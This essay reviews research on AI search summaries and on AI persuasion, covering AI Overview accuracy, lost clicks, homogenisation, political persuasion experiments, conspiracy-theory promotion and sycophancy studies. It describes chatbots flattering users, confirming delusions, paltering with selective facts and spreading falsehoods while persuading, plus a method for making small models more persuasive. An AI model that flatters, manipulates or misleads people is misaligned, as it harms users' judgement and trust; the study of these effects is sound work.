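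The conditions are least secure when a system comes to outperform people in a critical field, which is the case that matters most to the strong conclusion. Marchal and colleagues suggest judging the quality of such a system's reasoning by criteria such as plausibility, testability and internal consistency. A fluent model can give a wrong answer that is both plausible and consistent, so testability is more useful. The reservoir engineers could require the system to predict in October what each river gauge will read every week until spring, and to specify the reading at which it would change its advice. Ordinary weeks would not test its judgement of a fifty-year flood, but a run of missed predictions would give the engineers a reason to lower the reservoir before a flood came.

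## AI as the gateway to information

Unlike the reservoir engineers, who know that they are relying on an AI system, many people read AI-written answers without having looked for one. When they type a question into Google, an AI Overview, which is a summary that a language model composes from web pages, appears above the links. Google says that more than two billion people see these summaries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the text. If premise 1, that AI will mediate a large share of what people know, has come true anywhere yet, it is most likely in search.

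### From a page of links to one answer

Suppose the kitchen fitter wants to know whether closing a street pushes accidents onto the roads nearby. A few years ago, a search would have given her a page of links, perhaps to a council report, a local newspaper, a residents' campaign and a road-safety charity. Google chose and ordered the links, so the list wasn't neutral, but she could see that the campaign and the charity disagreed, and she decided which sources to read. Now she may read a two-paragraph AI answer and stop. Gutoreva and colleagues worry that AI combines search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which leaves people fewer chances to judge what they are reading. At each stage, errors can enter and she loses sight of some of the information.

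Google shows an AI-written overview for only some searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7 per cent of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent of the rest. They appeared for 26.6 per cent of health searches but only 7.5 per cent of political ones. Google says it limits overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria, so a reader who gets no overview cannot tell why.

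In the next stage, retrieval, the system fetches pages that may bear on the question. The fitter doesn't see this pool, and it differs from the list she would have got from an ordinary search. In one comparison, 29.8 per cent of the domains that overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same search. A good page may be absent because its publisher has blocked Google from summarising it. The pool may also include bad pages. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports one such case, uncovered by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

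The system selects which pages to use from the pool, and the reader no longer sees the rest. An unsuitable choice can ruin the answer. In one test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini drew on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as news.

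Researchers disagree about how good the selection usually is. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources than ordinary search, and more with low credibility. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, the pages cited by overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results beside them. Their data are newer and their scale is finer, so their findings probably describe today's overviews better. But the scale covers only about 60 per cent of the cited pages, and most of the unrated pages are on social media and company sites. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram are among the five sites that overviews cite most.

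During synthesis, the system combines information from the pages and can omit disagreements between them. One overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, although one cited page gave 2023 and another 2024. This matters little for a film, but a summary of the evidence on street closures could hide a real dispute in the same way.

Even when the source is correct, an AI system's wording can change its meaning. An overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the page it cited explained that the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Answers can drop a source's hedges, and the toolkit that the EBU published with its study lists an over-confident tone among the common faults. It also lists oversensitivity to how the user phrases the question, including sycophancy. For example, if the fitter asks why street closures cause accidents, the answer may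 assume that they do.

Citations are supposed to let readers check a chatbot's answer against its source, but the links have to work. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's five main stories in Quebec every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, he collected 839 links. Only 311 led to an actual article, and the chatbot's summary matched the article in only 142 of those cases.

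### How many people get their answers this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to look for information. More people, 60 per cent, said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they did. The share who said they read them was 72 per cent among adults under 30, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

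AI is less established as a gateway to news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Press Gazette adds that use is not rising in Britain or the United States. A Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?* found that only 1 per cent of Americans turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. Google also chooses not to show AI overviews for many searches about breaking news.

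Estimates of how often AI overviews appear vary considerably. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7 per cent of their searches, but half of those searches were about sport, and most were short phrases rather than questions. In an experiment that recorded the everyday searches of about a thousand Americans in early 2026, the figure was 42 per cent. Premise 1 therefore already holds for ordinary questions in the United States, at least in the sense that AI writes the first thing many people read, but it doesn't yet hold for news.

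### Who still clicks

Reading a summary first does little harm to people's ability to check information if they then open the sources, but mostly they don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from 2025 and found that people clicked on a search result in 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview and 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They very rarely clicked on the sources inside the overview. We can't conclude from these figures that overviews caused the difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and a couple of sentences may be enough to answer many questions.

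The experiment with the 42 per cent figure deals with this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Participants generally did not recognise what had changed. On searches that triggered an overview, participants clicked on an average of 0.61 unpaid results per search when it was removed and 0.38 when it was shown, a fall of 38 per cent. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches stayed the same.

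The paper is a preliminary draft, and a later summary, Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, gives the fall as 39.8 per cent. The summary also reports that the visitors who still arrive spent no longer on the sites than other visitors did, which doesn't support the hope that they are the more interested ones.

Many people who use chatbots for news say they check the original source. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is more than four in ten of the chatbot users. They were also more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify the story or find out about the source. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, and these users are mostly keen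 followers of the news, but the answers suggest that some still check when the format makes it easy not to.

Publishers have lost traffic, though AI is only part of the reason. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which AI overviews had presumably not affected. They estimated a loss of about 15 per cent, according to Xu and colleagues. *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* cites figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat for the year to 2025. Visits from Google search fell by 34 per cent overall and by 60 per cent for small publishers, while publishers' total traffic fell by only 6 per cent. Google maintains that the number of clicks it sends to websites has been stable.

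Some of the most alarming figures on lost search traffic are weaker evidence of harm from AI overviews than they seem. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 per cent of its search traffic and cut 21 per cent of its staff. But the traffic decline ran from April 2022 to April 2025, and Google began to roll out overviews only in 2024. Users may also be adjusting their habits. Among searches for terms that bring up overviews, the share that ended without a click fell from more than 45 per cent in January 2025 to 38 per cent that October, according to data from the marketing firm Semrush cited by AdExchanger.

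Even so, the randomised result is strong evidence for half of premise 4. Overviews remove an occasion for many people to check the information, whether or not they also make people less able to check it. They also reduce the income of the people who write the pages, which could eventually shrink the public knowledge that the summaries draw on.

### How accurate the answers are

The EBU study is one of the largest international tests of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Poor sourcing affected 31 per cent, inaccuracy 20 per cent and missing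 context 14 per cent.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one.

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so Goldman's test of interests applies to them as much as to Google. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users do and which may have made sourcing harder. But they published their method in detail, and others have since got similar results. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a replication presented in January 2026 by Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish research body,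 came out close to the original. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Better models may therefore correct wrong dates before they correct misleading emphasis, which is much harder for readers to notice.

Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages supported 89 per cent of the claims. For 4.1 per cent, the pages contradicted the claim or conflicted with one another, and they did not mention the remaining 7 per cent. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, of which between one and two were unsupported. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, and some may have been based on the videos and social media posts that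 the researchers left out. Overviews with more credible sources were not much more faithful to them, so citing better pages would not solve the problem.

The kitchen fitter needs to know whether these answers are worse than what she would otherwise have read. Neither study scored human-written answers on the same scale, so only a rough comparison is possible. If she would have read the cited page itself, the overview can only add mistakes. For example, if 95 per cent of the page's claims are right, and the summary departs from the page 4 per cent of the time and is wrong whenever it does, about 91 per cent of what she reads is right. If she would have clicked on the first promising link, she might well have landed on a worse page, and the overview could be more accurate. It is very probably more accurate than the answer she would get by casually asking a friend.

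### When everyone is wrong together

An error rate does not show how errors are spread among people. Suppose 1,000 people use 1,000 independent sources, each of which is wrong on 5 per cent of questions. On any one question, about 50 people are wrong and the other 950 can correct them. If all 1,000 switch to a single source that is wrong on only 2 per cent of questions, the number of wrong answers over a hundred questions falls from about 5,000 to about 2,000. But everyone is then wrong on the same two questions, so nobody in the group can correct the others.

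Which arrangement is better depends on how well people correct one another. If they never compare notes, the single source leaves far fewer mistakes. If conversation, argument and published corrections fix more than 60 per cent of the scattered mistakes, fewer than 2,000 remain and the independent sources are better. Their advantage is clearer in decisions by majority vote, because a majority of the 1,000 independent people will almost never be wrong, whereas the shared source gives everyone the wrong answer to two questions in a hundred. A colleague may notice when one kitchen fitter has the wrong figure for the weight a plasterboard wall will bear, but if the whole trade has the same wrong figure, the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer's cupboards fall.

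Real sources were never independent, since newspapers print the same agency reports and neighbours repeat one another. Also, not everybody will use the same system. If 50 of the 1,000 people keep their own sources, about 47 will still have the right answer on each of the two bad questions, though they will have to convince the 950 who use the system. AI makes the problem worse only if it replaces a more varied mix of sources, and whether it does is partly an empirical question.

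Homogenisation is the narrowing of the range of answers, ideas or beliefs when many people use the same few systems. It isn't always bad, since people's beliefs also become more alike when they all learn the correct dose of a drug. Aral and colleagues found that AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search in every category of information they examined. They also cite experiments in which people using a language model asked for and read a narrower set of views than those using a conventional search engine, and in which an opinionated tone tended to reinforce what the user already thought. These experiments measure what people look for and read, so they don't show that a whole population's opinions converge over years.

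Overviews seem to narrow what readers see by reducing many sources to one account, even though they draw on a wider spread of sites than ordinary search results do. In the data Xu and colleagues collected, the five most-cited sites supplied 20 per cent of the overviews' citations, while the five most common sites supplied 47 per cent of ordinary first-page links. Readers can still find that variety by clicking the overviews' links.

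Asking several assistants would restore some variety if they made different mistakes, but the EBU results suggest that they share some of them. Apart from sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. If half the questions on a test were as hard as the first and half as easy as the second, two assistants would both go wrong on about 12 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent if each assistant's errors were spread randomly across the test. Two assistants that go wrong on the same question need not make the same mistake, and a fast-moving trade dispute is hard for human reporters too.

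### What the gateway gives people

The kitchen fitter's neighbour, who reads little English, could ask a chatbot for the council's forty-page traffic plan in Portuguese, have it explain the technical terms, and then ask what happens to her bus stop. She couldn't get that help from a page of links or from most councils. People who use chatbots for news give similar reasons in the Reuters Institute survey. The most common, at 42 per cent, is wanting more depth or explanation, and 33 per cent want news translated into their preferred language.

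A third of these users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. These readers are using AI to check their sources, the opposite of what premise 4 predicts, although they then have to trust the chatbot's opinion. Americans who have noticed an effect on themselves are mostly positive. About three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5 per cent said that chatbots hurt their ability to stay informed.

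The strongest evidence against all this comes from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which people who went two weeks without the overviews rated the quality of their results and the ease of finding information just as highly as people who kept them. But the participants were Americans with desktop computers who searched often and, presumably, well. The experiment shows that overviews add little for such people, but it provides almost no evidence about the neighbour with the traffic plan.

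### Provenance, plural answers and payment

The most popular remedy is visible provenance, a clear record of where each claim comes from. Publishers want it for their own sake. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an EBU executive complains that AI companies hide the bylines and editorial principles through which journalists earn trust. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which readers' trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited, and Aral and colleagues found that adding references significantly raised trust in AI search results.

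That trust is misplaced when the linked page doesn't contain the claim and the reader never opens it. Printing the supporting sentence from the source next to each claim would help more, because readers could check the claim at a glance instead of having to click. Companies could also check claims before publishing them. Xu and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with sources, and its results agreed with human judgement in 98 of 100 sampled cases. Google could presumably run a similar check and delete the claims that fail.

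Moving the summary down the page is an easier remedy with better evidence. Agarwal and Sen found that the loss of clicks was concentrated in searches where the summary sat at the very top. People were equally satisfied with no summary, so they would probably lose little if it appeared lower.

Showing several answers side by side would reveal disagreement that a single combined answer hides. If three independent sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong on less than 1 per cent of questions, but chatbots are not independent. For the street closure, showing the council's case beside the residents' and the charity's would be more useful than showing Gemini's answer beside ChatGPT's. The idea is plausible, but there is still no good evidence that readers would use such a display.

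Payment is meant to keep sources in business. During the weeks that Xu and colleagues studied, publishers could keep their pages out of overviews only by using controls that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search, a risk few can take. Stronach reports in *Study* that Google has since promised new controls and will test them first in Britain. In the same piece, Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for an open web, objects that the rules give publishers no way to earn money from their content and leave enforcement unclear. If a newspaper opts out alone, the overview may also cite a rival instead, and if careful publishers leave together, the summaries will have to rely on worse sources.

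Some publishers need payment more than others. A study described by PPC Land found that ChatGPT's search feature sends a larger share of its visitors to non-profit and subscription sites than Google does, and a smaller share to sites funded by advertising. Those sites earn nothing from an article unless someone visits, so a local paper that relies on advertising would benefit most from payment, though it is probably least able to demand it.

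## How AI changes what people believe

Google's search summaries influence readers mainly through what they include and leave out, and nobody designs them to persuade. But anyone can instruct a chatbot to persuade people, and researchers have done so in about a hundred thousand conversations to measure how much opinions change. Opinions did change, often considerably, which is the best evidence for premise 3, that mediation shapes outcomes and does not merely transmit them. Whether this is harmful depends partly on how the AI persuades people.

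### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose the kitchen fitter is undecided about closing her street, talks to a chatbot, and comes away in favour. The chatbot informed her if it answered her questions without aiming at either conclusion. It persuaded her if it aimed at a conclusion and led her there with reasons she would still endorse after learning how it chose them. It manipulated her if its influence depended on her not seeing how it worked. This test applies whether or not anybody meant to influence her, and whether or not the conclusion is true, since a trick can lead someone to a true belief.

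Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) that a technology undermines citizens' autonomy if it distorts the information they need, limits their options without their knowledge, or presses them toward a particular conclusion. The last condition is too strict, because honest campaigners also press people toward a conclusion.

If the council runs a chatbot that openly supports the closure and argues for it, that is persuasion, and the fitter can allow for the council's interest as she would a broker's commission. The case is less clear if the chatbot makes forty factual claims in fifteen minutes. Each may be a reason she could endorse, but she can't examine them all, and she may give in because there are so many.

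Now suppose the chatbot says, truthfully, that accidents fell on the streets that other towns closed, but omits that they rose on the roads nearby. All speakers leave things out, but this omission is manipulative if the chatbot left the fact out because it would have changed her mind. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering.

Flattery is harder to recognise. The fitter describes a row with a neighbour over the closure, and the chatbot tells her she handled it well. If it would have praised her however she had behaved, its praise is no evidence that she handled the row well. She would not want the praise to convince her if she knew this, so it fails the test, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead her.

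*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends the worry to sound arguments. If machines can argue convincingly for anything, the fact that an argument is convincing is weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, in which a belief loses its support even though no evidence has turned up against it. People might then reasonably distrust good arguments along with bad ones. The size of this effect depends on whether AI argues as effectively for false claims as for true ones, which researchers can test.

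### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for it, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved about 9 points toward the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation.

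Model size and personal tailoring, which many people had expected to be the source of danger, had small effects. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and personal information added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but in the larger study a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

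The researchers gave the AI eight different instructions for persuading people, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim presented as fact in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

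Extra training also made a weak model more persuasive. Researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would shift opinions most, then had the chatbot generate at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and send the one the second model rated highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without the safeguards that large companies put on theirs.

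Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

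But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of true ones and starts producing false ones. If so, the inaccuracy is a by-product that developers might remove without making the model less persuasive. That would help honest campaigns, but it would not stop anyone from using the model dishonestly.

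A companion paper in *Nature*, by Lin and colleagues, found that brief chats with chatbots moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters toward him, and those arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters toward her. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the usual belief that people's political views are exceedingly hard to change.

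Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that real campaigns may work differently. Knowing this may have weakened the measured effect by putting people on their guard, or inflated it by encouraging some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, were more troubled that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. Two campaigns could both instruct their chatbots to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

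### AI against debaters and fundraisers

To judge how large a 9-point shift is, it helps to know how much a person could achieve in the same few minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policy questions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, 7.2 for the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for championship debaters.

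The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two more sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they moved people by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI did.

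The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from how much it said. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

This makes the first of the fitter's cases, the chatbot that argues openly, harder to classify. If people changed their minds because each new fact gave them another reason, or because a longer list was more likely to include the one they cared about, the AI persuaded them. If they took the length of the list as a sign that the case must be strong, the influence was closer to manipulation, because a fast writer can produce a long list for either side. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from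 their data which explanation is right. They did find that participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods, and were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when many of its claims were inaccurate as when few were.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with one of the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking with AI raised it by about 21 pence. The donations were real but small, and the text format favoured AI, which types instantly, over canvassers who normally persuade donors by speaking to them.

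Most of these effects faded. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

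### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed conspiracy theories to discuss them with a chatbot that offered specific counter-evidence. Participants' belief fell and was still lower two months later, an encouraging result because such people had often been considered beyond argument. It raised the question of whether the same method could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

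In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to lie. Participants' belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects, so its safeguards made no visible difference. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and ended the conversation at 99 per cent.

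Kokotajlo doubted in 2020 that the better case would win if everyone had argument-making software. The average result supports his doubt. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But arguments for the truth were more likely to change people's minds by a large amount. Of those who heard the case against a theory, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

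Debunking a theory also had a far larger effect than promoting it on what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in support of their theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any of the four models tested argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect, in which case beliefs induced by AI might spread less readily than they form.

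A second conversation that rebutted the false claims also worked, leaving people about 6 points less inclined to believe the theory than at the start. The participant worried about aircraft finished at 10 per cent. But the correction came at once, with an admission that the AI had misled them, and someone misled at home gets neither the correction nor the admission. Since Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure, the experiments also do not show that AI can convert a firm sceptic.

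### Influence that nobody intends

In all these experiments, someone had told the AI what to argue. Nobody told the chatbot what to argue in the fitter's letter to the council, but it added two arguments of its own. If she now believes those arguments, the chatbot has changed her views while helping her express them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The researchers chose the slant, but a commercial assistant may pick one up from its training text without anyone choosing it. A writer who adopts a suggestion also has less reason to be on guard than someone in a debate, because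 the words appear as her own. This is one way the belief offloading that Guingrich and colleagues describe could happen without anyone deciding to do it.

Sycophancy, by contrast, hardens opinions that people already hold. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models told the writer otherwise in 51 per cent of cases, on average.

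Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models or a non-sycophantic one. Users of the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than users of the other version. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain these differences. People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

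The experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with a blunter one, but had no group who talked to a friend instead. Friends also take sides, but a friend who has met the other person, or who may have to hear about the quarrel again next week, has some reason to be frank. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has an incentive to make it less frank.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two academic groups. They had Claude classify 1.5 million of its own conversations with consumers from one week in December 2025 to find exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality, replace her moral judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. One of their hypothetical cases resembles the fitter's letter. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time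 asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect what she thinks.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might, for example, confirm a user's delusion of persecution, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, which the authors consider conservative, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

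Sycophantic agreement was the most common way the AI distorted reality, ahead of invented facts. Typically the user sought confirmation, got it, and built on it. In other conversations, people asked for the exact words of a message to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Some later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Yet when users rated conversations, they approved of the potentially harmful ones more often than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

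These rates measure what could go wrong. Signs that a person had actually taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them. But a transcript can't show what someone would have believed without Claude. A man who already thinks his colleagues are spying on him might think so anyway. Anthropic has an interest in low figures, but it also published the unflattering finding that its customers like the worrying conversations.

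### From the laboratory to society

Nobody has yet shown that AI is changing what a whole country believes. Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, and in the contest between AI and human persuaders the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. Both Hackenburg papers treat getting people's attention as a serious obstacle, and the later one adds that a message's reach varies far more than its persuasiveness.

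A weak influence that reaches most people can change average opinion more than a strong one that reaches few. If one adult in a hundred has a conversation that shifts their opinion by 13 points, the average moves by 0.13 points. If 60 per cent of adults, roughly the share of Americans who told Pew that they read AI search summaries, read something that shifts their opinion by half a point, the average moves by 0.3 points.

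AI mediation is the kind of influence that reaches most people. A fitter who has no time for a political chatbot still gives her attention to the one drafting her letter. A long conversation isn't necessary either. In the 2025 experiments, 200-word messages moved people by about 7 points, and a search summary can be that long. But those messages were written to persuade, and researchers don't yet know how far readers move when an ordinary answer leans one way.

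Fading is a weaker objection, because people can talk to the same system again. Suppose each conversation moves someone one point, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives each month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at about 1.7 points, when the monthly loss equals the gain. With one a week, it levels off at about 5. The true figure could be higher, since about a seventh of the effect in the 2026 experiments lasted for most of a year, far more than steady fading at that rate would leave. It could also be much lower if later conversations have less effect than the first or push in different directions. A campaign would find it hard to arrange repeated conversations that all push the same way, but a chatbot with a constant slant would produce them automatically.

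Rival persuaders may cancel each other out, as advertising by two large political parties often seems to. If both sides have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, the result may be close to what it would have been without them. This reasoning fails when the two sides reach different people, or when the company that runs the only system in the conversation favours one of them. It also doesn't apply when a chatbot sycophantically agrees with a user about a private matter, such as her opinion of a neighbour, because nobody is campaigning to persuade her that she is wrong.

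The experiments also found that AI can persuade people who start out disagreeing with it. In 2025, participants who had disagreed with a statement moved by about 15 points, compared with 9 for all participants, and in 2026 almost half of those who opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. Opponents moved more partly because they had further to move. These samples exclude people who would never discuss politics with a machine, and they may be the hardest to persuade.

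People's susceptibility to AI persuasion may change as they get used to it. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while people who used it often moved less. If users become warier with experience, the effects could shrink. But frequent users may differ from other people in ways unrelated to experience. Sycophancy could also work against any growing wariness, since Cheng and colleagues found that it raises trust.

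A popular system also talks to many people at once, so a small slant has an effect that isn't visible in any single conversation. If three neighbours repeat its argument for the closure, the fitter will probably count three independent opinions, a mistake that Enríquez and colleagues say is common. For belief, premise 3 is well established over minutes and fairly well established over weeks. Over years, and for whole populations, it rests on reasoning of this kind.

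### Training, labels and the law

Telling a model to be truthful can greatly reduce its ability to promote conspiracy theories. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23 per cent to 6 per cent, and the resulting rise in belief fell from about 12 points to 4.6. Sometimes the model started out supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Its ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories hardly changed.

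The model could still mislead people to some extent because it picked out suggestive facts and left out the context, much as the council's imaginary chatbot did with the accident figures. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would pass nearly all of them. The better remedy is a model that considers the whole argument and declines to make it. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had trained by its ordinary methods, mostly refused to promote the theories, and people's belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, so companies can make models that refuse, but they have to choose to do so. Such refusals also don't address the risk from small models that anyone can retrain at home.

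Disclosure seems to be less effective. Labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive in earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, and voters in the election study shifted their views even though they knew the chatbot's purpose. People still have good reason to want to know who or what is addressing them. The debaters' results suggest that limiting a chatbot to short, slow messages would be more effective, but it would also deprive people of information they might want.

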